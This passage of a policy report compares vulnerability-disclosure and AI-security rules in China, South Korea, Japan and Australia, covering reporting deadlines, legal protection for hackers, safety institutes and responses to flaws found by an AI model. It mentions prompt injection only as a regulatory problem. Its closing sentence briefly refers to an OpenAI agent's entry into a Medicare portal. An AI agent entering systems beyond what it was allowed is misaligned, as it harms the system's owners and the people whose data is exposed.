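The main duties fall on product suppliers. According to the law firm Garrigues, a supplier that detects a vulnerability must act immediately to verify it and, if the flaw is in another company's component, notify that company immediately. The supplier then has two days to report the flaw to the industry ministry's online platform. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the two-day deadline but applies it to "network operators", while Garrigues and other accounts of the rules apply it to suppliers.

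According to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, suppliers and network operators must keep a channel open for vulnerability reports and retain records of them for at least six months. The government encourages people to report flaws to suppliers, and encourages suppliers to pay rewards.

Researchers face tighter limits on what they can publish or share:

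- They may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the industry ministry, according to B2B Cyber Security, a German trade news site.
- They may not give unpublished flaws to foreign entities, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.
- During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish any flaw, Global Times also reports.

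The second limit could make it harder to deal with a weakness that affects products in several countries, because a researcher in China could not simply send the details to a foreign coordination centre such as CERT/CC and ask it to warn everyone.

In the translation that The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* quotes, Article 4 of the rules bans "illegally" collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. Research that follows the other rules should therefore remain lawful, although researchers may find it hard to tell what is allowed. Some English-language coverage made the rules sound like a ban on all vulnerability research. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, for example, summarises Article 4 as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" such information, without that qualifier.

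Under a two-day reporting rule, the Chinese government could learn of a vulnerability before the public does. Meta confirmed the React flaw of 2025 on 30 November, and the React team published a fix on 3 December. The ministry would have known by 2 December, a day before the public. If a repair took longer, as Microsoft's repair of Copilot did, a government with the same rule could know about the flaw for months before users were safe.

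### Whether the rules cover AI models

It is unclear whether the 2021 rules apply to AI models themselves. They cover network products, and the apps and server software that people use to access a chatbot fit that description well. If a flaw in the app let outsiders read users' conversations, the supplier would probably have to report it within two days.

It is harder to say whether the vulnerability rules cover a model that follows hostile instructions hidden in a document. The ministry could argue that the model is part of the product, so its weaknesses are the product's weaknesses. The generative AI standard partly supports this reading, because it calls flaws in models on users' devices "model security vulnerabilities" and expects providers to patch them. But the standard doesn't require providers to report those flaws to the ministry, and it came four years after the vulnerability rules.

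The rules are also hard to apply to prompt injection. The two-day deadline starts when the supplier discovers a flaw, but developers already know that their models are open to this kind of attack. They might have to report every new wording that works, which would overwhelm the ministry, or only attacks that expose data or take control of a system.

If an AI model finds a flaw in a router or a browser, the flaw is in a network product, so the supplier's duty should be the same as if a person had found it. More capable models would therefore increase the number of unpatched flaws that suppliers must report to the ministry.

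### Early notice to the state

The official aim of the suppliers' duties is defensive. According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), they are meant to ensure that suppliers patch flaws promptly, release information about them reasonably and help users take precautions. This aim is a reason to regulate disclosure but does not explain why the ministry needs a report within two days, often before a patch exists. One plausible explanation is that early notice lets officials warn hospitals and power companies or put pressure on a slow supplier.

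Critics think that the vulnerability reports also help China's hackers. According to B2B Cyber Security, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that China controls several hacking groups and could immediately use the information for attacks. The think tank's experts assume that the steady supply of zero-day flaws comes from the ministry's database.

The rules give officials the opportunity to pass reported flaws to state hackers. But the hackers' steady supply of zero-days is weak evidence that officials do so, because skilled hackers also find flaws themselves. Stronger evidence would be a case where a supplier reported a flaw to the ministry and state hackers then used it before a patch came out, especially if nobody else outside the company knew about it.

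Chinese suppliers must report to the ministry even if they distrust it. The NSA's role in Gold Eagle raises a similar worry in the United States, but American companies can decline to report to the clearinghouse.

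## South Korea, Japan and Australia

South Korea, Japan and Australia have few of the leading AI developers, so their testing bodies depend on foreign companies for early access to the most capable models. Companies can withhold that access, as Anthropic did from all three governments and Britain's AISI when it kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States. All three countries still plan to test models. South Korea has also gone furthest on reporting flaws, because it intends to make it legal for outside hackers to look for them.

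### South Korea's action plan

South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, adopted a three-year plan on 25 February 2026, according to *South Korea approves three-year roadmap to drive global AI leadership push* (Yoo, 2026). The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), contains 326 recommendations, most with a named ministry and a deadline. The committee finished a draft in November 2025, then briefed 330 institutions and groups and invited public comments.

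South Korea's plan divides security testing between two bodies. By the end of 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT is to have a system for continuously checking the AI models South Korea is developing for itself. By mid-2027, the National Intelligence Service is to have a red-teaming system and a permanent site for practice attacks, both for the public sector. Private security firms and outside hackers would take part. Neither task covers access to foreign models before their release.

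South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024. A later law, the AI Basic Act, provides for such an institute to research and analyse safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

By the end of 2026, the science ministry is also due to set up an AI-ISAC that the private sector would lead. Small firms would get emergency help to recover from attacks on their AI systems, including prompt injection.

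### A legal route for outside hackers

South Korean law prohibits entering a company's network without permission, even to report a flaw. The committee proposed to change this in *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a roadmap for vulnerability disclosure with the same date as the action plan. The roadmap followed a rise in reported intrusions from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025. The victims included large telecoms companies that held official security certificates. Inspectors check certified companies once a year, mostly against a list of procedures, which is a poor test of whether a hacker could get in.

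The government already rewards people who report flaws in products, but companies don't have to act on the reports. It received 2,525 reports in 2025, and only about three flaws became public. The table compares that scheme with the proposed one.

| | Current reward scheme | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What hackers may test | Mainly products such as software | Any network or service within the organisation's published policy, at any time |
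| Repair | Up to the company | Compulsory, for example within 90 days of a report |
| Publication | Up to the company | Compulsory after the repair, with the option of anonymity |
| Legal protection | None | Immunity for intrusion and for seeing personal data by accident, if the hacker follows the policy |
| Payment | Small government rewards | Larger rewards and links to bug bounties |

Public bodies would eventually have to take part. Companies could choose whether to join, and those that did would get credit towards security certificates, an advantage in bids for public contracts, and lower fines after a data breach. The reduction in fines could be valuable, since they can reach 3% of a company's total revenue.

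The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) would receive and sort reports for small organisations, which will probably need the help. The committee cites the Pentagon's 2016 bug bounty as a success because hackers found 138 valid flaws for $75,000, far less than the cost of a conventional audit. But the hackers submitted 1,189 reports, so staff had to read more than eight for every valid flaw.

The committee planned a pilot with perhaps five to ten organisations in 2026, wider voluntary participation in 2027, and then changes to the law to protect hackers. The action plan tells ministries to pursue the legal changes within 2027, whereas the roadmap says only "as soon as possible". Until the law changes, hackers depend on agreements with each organisation and on officials' interpretation of existing law. Even if an organisation agrees to tests of its own network, it can't waive the rights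 of a customer whose data a hacker happens to see.

The scheme is designed for networks and digital products, so it fits a flaw in a chatbot's server better than a flaw in the model. A company could include its chatbot in its policy, but a 90-day repair deadline would be hard to apply to prompt injection. The immunity covers intrusion and personal data, so it would not stop AI companies from closing researchers' accounts.

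Some hackers may worry that the intelligence service could keep a flaw secret and use it for spying, which is also the concern about the NSA's part in Gold Eagle. The service leads the scheme for public bodies, and a flaw in software that a ministry uses may also exist in software that foreign governments use. The action plan allows the service to do AI security work in the private sector only when another ministry asks for help, and it requires reports to parliament on that work. Those limits don't settle whether the service could keep a flaw for spying.

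HackerOne is the only outside security company in the roadmap's short list of consultations, which records a discussion with it on 24 December 2025. The proposal closely matches what HackerOne recommends to other governments, and the company could gain customers from it. But the president had already called for a "paradigm shift" in digital security on 2 December, and the committee drew heavily on existing American and European rules. HackerOne may have influenced the scheme's design more than the decision to create it.

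The roadmap scheduled the pilot for the second half of 2026, and the government later confirmed it would go ahead, according to Digital Today's *South Korea pilots always-on vulnerability reporting and remediation scheme*. Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds seminar on vulnerability reporting and remediation system* reports that the committee held a seminar in June on how to make the scheme permanent.

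### South Korea's response to Mythos

That spring South Korea also had to deal with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model was finding in ordinary software. Digital Today's *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats* says that the first report from Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a total of more than 16,000 flaws. Korean officials analysed 88 that were already public and found two that affected South Korea. On 24 May they issued a security notice and shared information about the two with companies, public bodies and the armed forces. They also asked the security chiefs of 28,000 companies to strengthen their defences.

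The 88 flaws were about 0.5% of the total. Keeping the rest private until suppliers have fixed them is normal in coordinated disclosure, but it meant Korean officials could not tell from public information how many of them affected their country. A government with early access to the model could at least have used it to search its own systems for flaws.

The government then organised itself to respond faster when flaws became public. According to The Asia Business Daily, a new Vulnerability Management Center at KISA would track flaws and patches and send recommendations to the same 28,000 security chiefs and to situation rooms across government. Its job is simpler than Gold Eagle's because it mainly has to tell the people who can install fixes about known flaws.

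South Korea's action plan also proposed a domestic AI security model, to reduce dependence on large foreign companies and keep sensitive information about threats in the country. In July the science minister said the government would develop one for the public sector that year, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. Such a model could be useful even if it is weaker than Mythos, because no foreign company or government could withdraw it.

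### Japan's two plans

Japan's Cabinet approved its first AI plan on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) mostly aims to get a hesitant country to use AI, but it also assigns the Japanese AI Safety Institute to evaluate the technical aspects of models and identify their risks. The evaluations would cover safety, security and what the plan calls "broader appropriateness".

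Japan's government promised to double the institute's staff immediately. Its benchmark was Britain's AISI, which it said had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. It did not state how many people the Japanese institute had or how much money it would get, so it is unclear how far Japan would still be from the British level. The plan does not provide for access to unreleased models or for people who want to report flaws.

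The institute's guide to evaluating AI safety, which reached version 1.20 on 7 July 2026, uses a similarly broad definition of AI safety. According to IPA's summary in *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), the definition includes fairness and privacy as well as weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside. Testers who follow the guide would look at problems that CAISI's security evaluations leave out, but they would have to spread a small staff over more subjects.

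Japan had expected to revise its plan about once a year, but the Cabinet approved a second one after less than seven months, on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) explains that AI agents had changed the situation, and warns that they might find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks by themselves. On security it goes well beyond the first plan:

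- The institute would evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, including their hacking ability.
- It would collect and share international information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents.
- Agencies would use frontier models to look for flaws in critical government systems.
- The government would urge software suppliers to use such models to find and fix flaws early.
- Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, it would warn infrastructure operators and start with measures in sectors such as finance, then extend them to others.

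Most of this depends on access to powerful models. The Japanese government says it will cooperate more with foreign agencies and AI developers, but also that Japan must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". These aims conflict in the short term, because the models best at finding flaws in Japanese systems are likely to be American. Using several suppliers would help if one company withdrew a model, but much less if the US government restricted access to all their models.

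The second plan's governance chapter covers sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but it does not name a place for outsiders to report them or offer researchers legal protection. That month, Japan co-signed CISA's advice to software suppliers, which recommends both. Japanese officials therefore support both measures but have not written them into their AI policy. They have promised to keep reviewing Japan's AI law, so they could still add them.

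### Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia published its National AI Plan in December 2025. The government decided to rely on existing laws and regulators, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to advise those regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, assigns the institute both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which affect people when someone uses the model.

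The institute is to test models, publish research and share what it learns with ministers, regulators and foreign partners. It would also help regulators ensure that AI companies obey Australian law. The chapter gives it no power to demand access to models. Australia takes part in joint testing through an international network of safety institutes. It is also negotiating a technology deal with the United States, but the chapter doesn't connect the deal to model access.

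The government pledged A$29.9 million to establish the institute in 2026, according to SBS News' *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. This is a small fraction of the British institute's funding, so the Australian institute has to be selective. It may do better to check how models behave in Australian hospitals or banks than to repeat expensive tests of hacking ability. In *Australia's plan for AI*, the industry department says the institute is already "monitoring, testing, and analysing" advanced AI.

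The safety chapter has no process for reporting flaws in AI systems. Australia was dealing with vulnerability disclosure separately, in its national cybersecurity strategy.

### HackerOne and the Australian cyber strategy

In July 2025 the Department of Home Affairs consulted on "Horizon 2", the part of the strategy that covers 2026 to 2028. It asked how to encourage companies to adopt disclosure policies and whether researchers needed a safe way to report flaws. iTnews' *Gov to encourage vuln research, puts insurers and NFPs on notice* reported that officials acknowledged they needed to better understand what was holding researchers back.

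HackerOne's *Submission to Horizon 2 Consultation* (2025) said that researchers risk prosecution for unauthorised access even if they act in good faith and cause no harm. The company wanted a defence in the Criminal Code for people who mean no harm, take no data and report promptly. It claimed that each dollar spent on disclosure programmes or bug bounties typically saves about 20 dollars in incident costs. That figure comes from HackerOne's own data, and the company sells both services.

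The consultation drew more than 170 public submissions, according to GovTech Review's *Home Affairs announces Horizon 2 of national cybersecurity strategy* (2026). The government published the resulting plan, the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026), on 11 June 2026.

| HackerOne's request | What the action plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, reporting tools and help with sorting reports | A toolkit for writing disclosure policies | Partly adopted |
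| A good-faith defence in the Criminal Code | A public statement on which cyber defence activities the law permits industry to carry out | Absent |
| Disclosure policies at critical infrastructure operators, by law or strong encouragement | Possible reform of the infrastructure law, with no mention of disclosure policies | Absent |
| Bug bounties at the Defence Department and other agencies | No provision | Absent |

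The toolkit is meant to save large organisations from writing a policy from scratch, and it should. But a company that doesn't want vulnerability reports can ignore it. The public statement is for businesses that defend their own networks, so it may not help a researcher who finds a vulnerability in someone else's, and it can't change the Criminal Code. Officials had asked about disclosure policies before HackerOne wrote to them, so even the toolkit is weak evidence of HackerOne's influence.

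The Horizon 2 plan responds to the growing use of AI by attackers. Home Affairs will assess whether Australia's crisis procedures could cope with a major AI incident, and will work with regulators and industry to learn about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. The AI Safety Institute will help the government stay ahead of AI threats. This new testing body also has the large additional task of setting out what the government expects of data centre developers.

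The incident work relies on sharing information through existing forums and creates no new duty to report, so it might not have revealed the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal any sooner.
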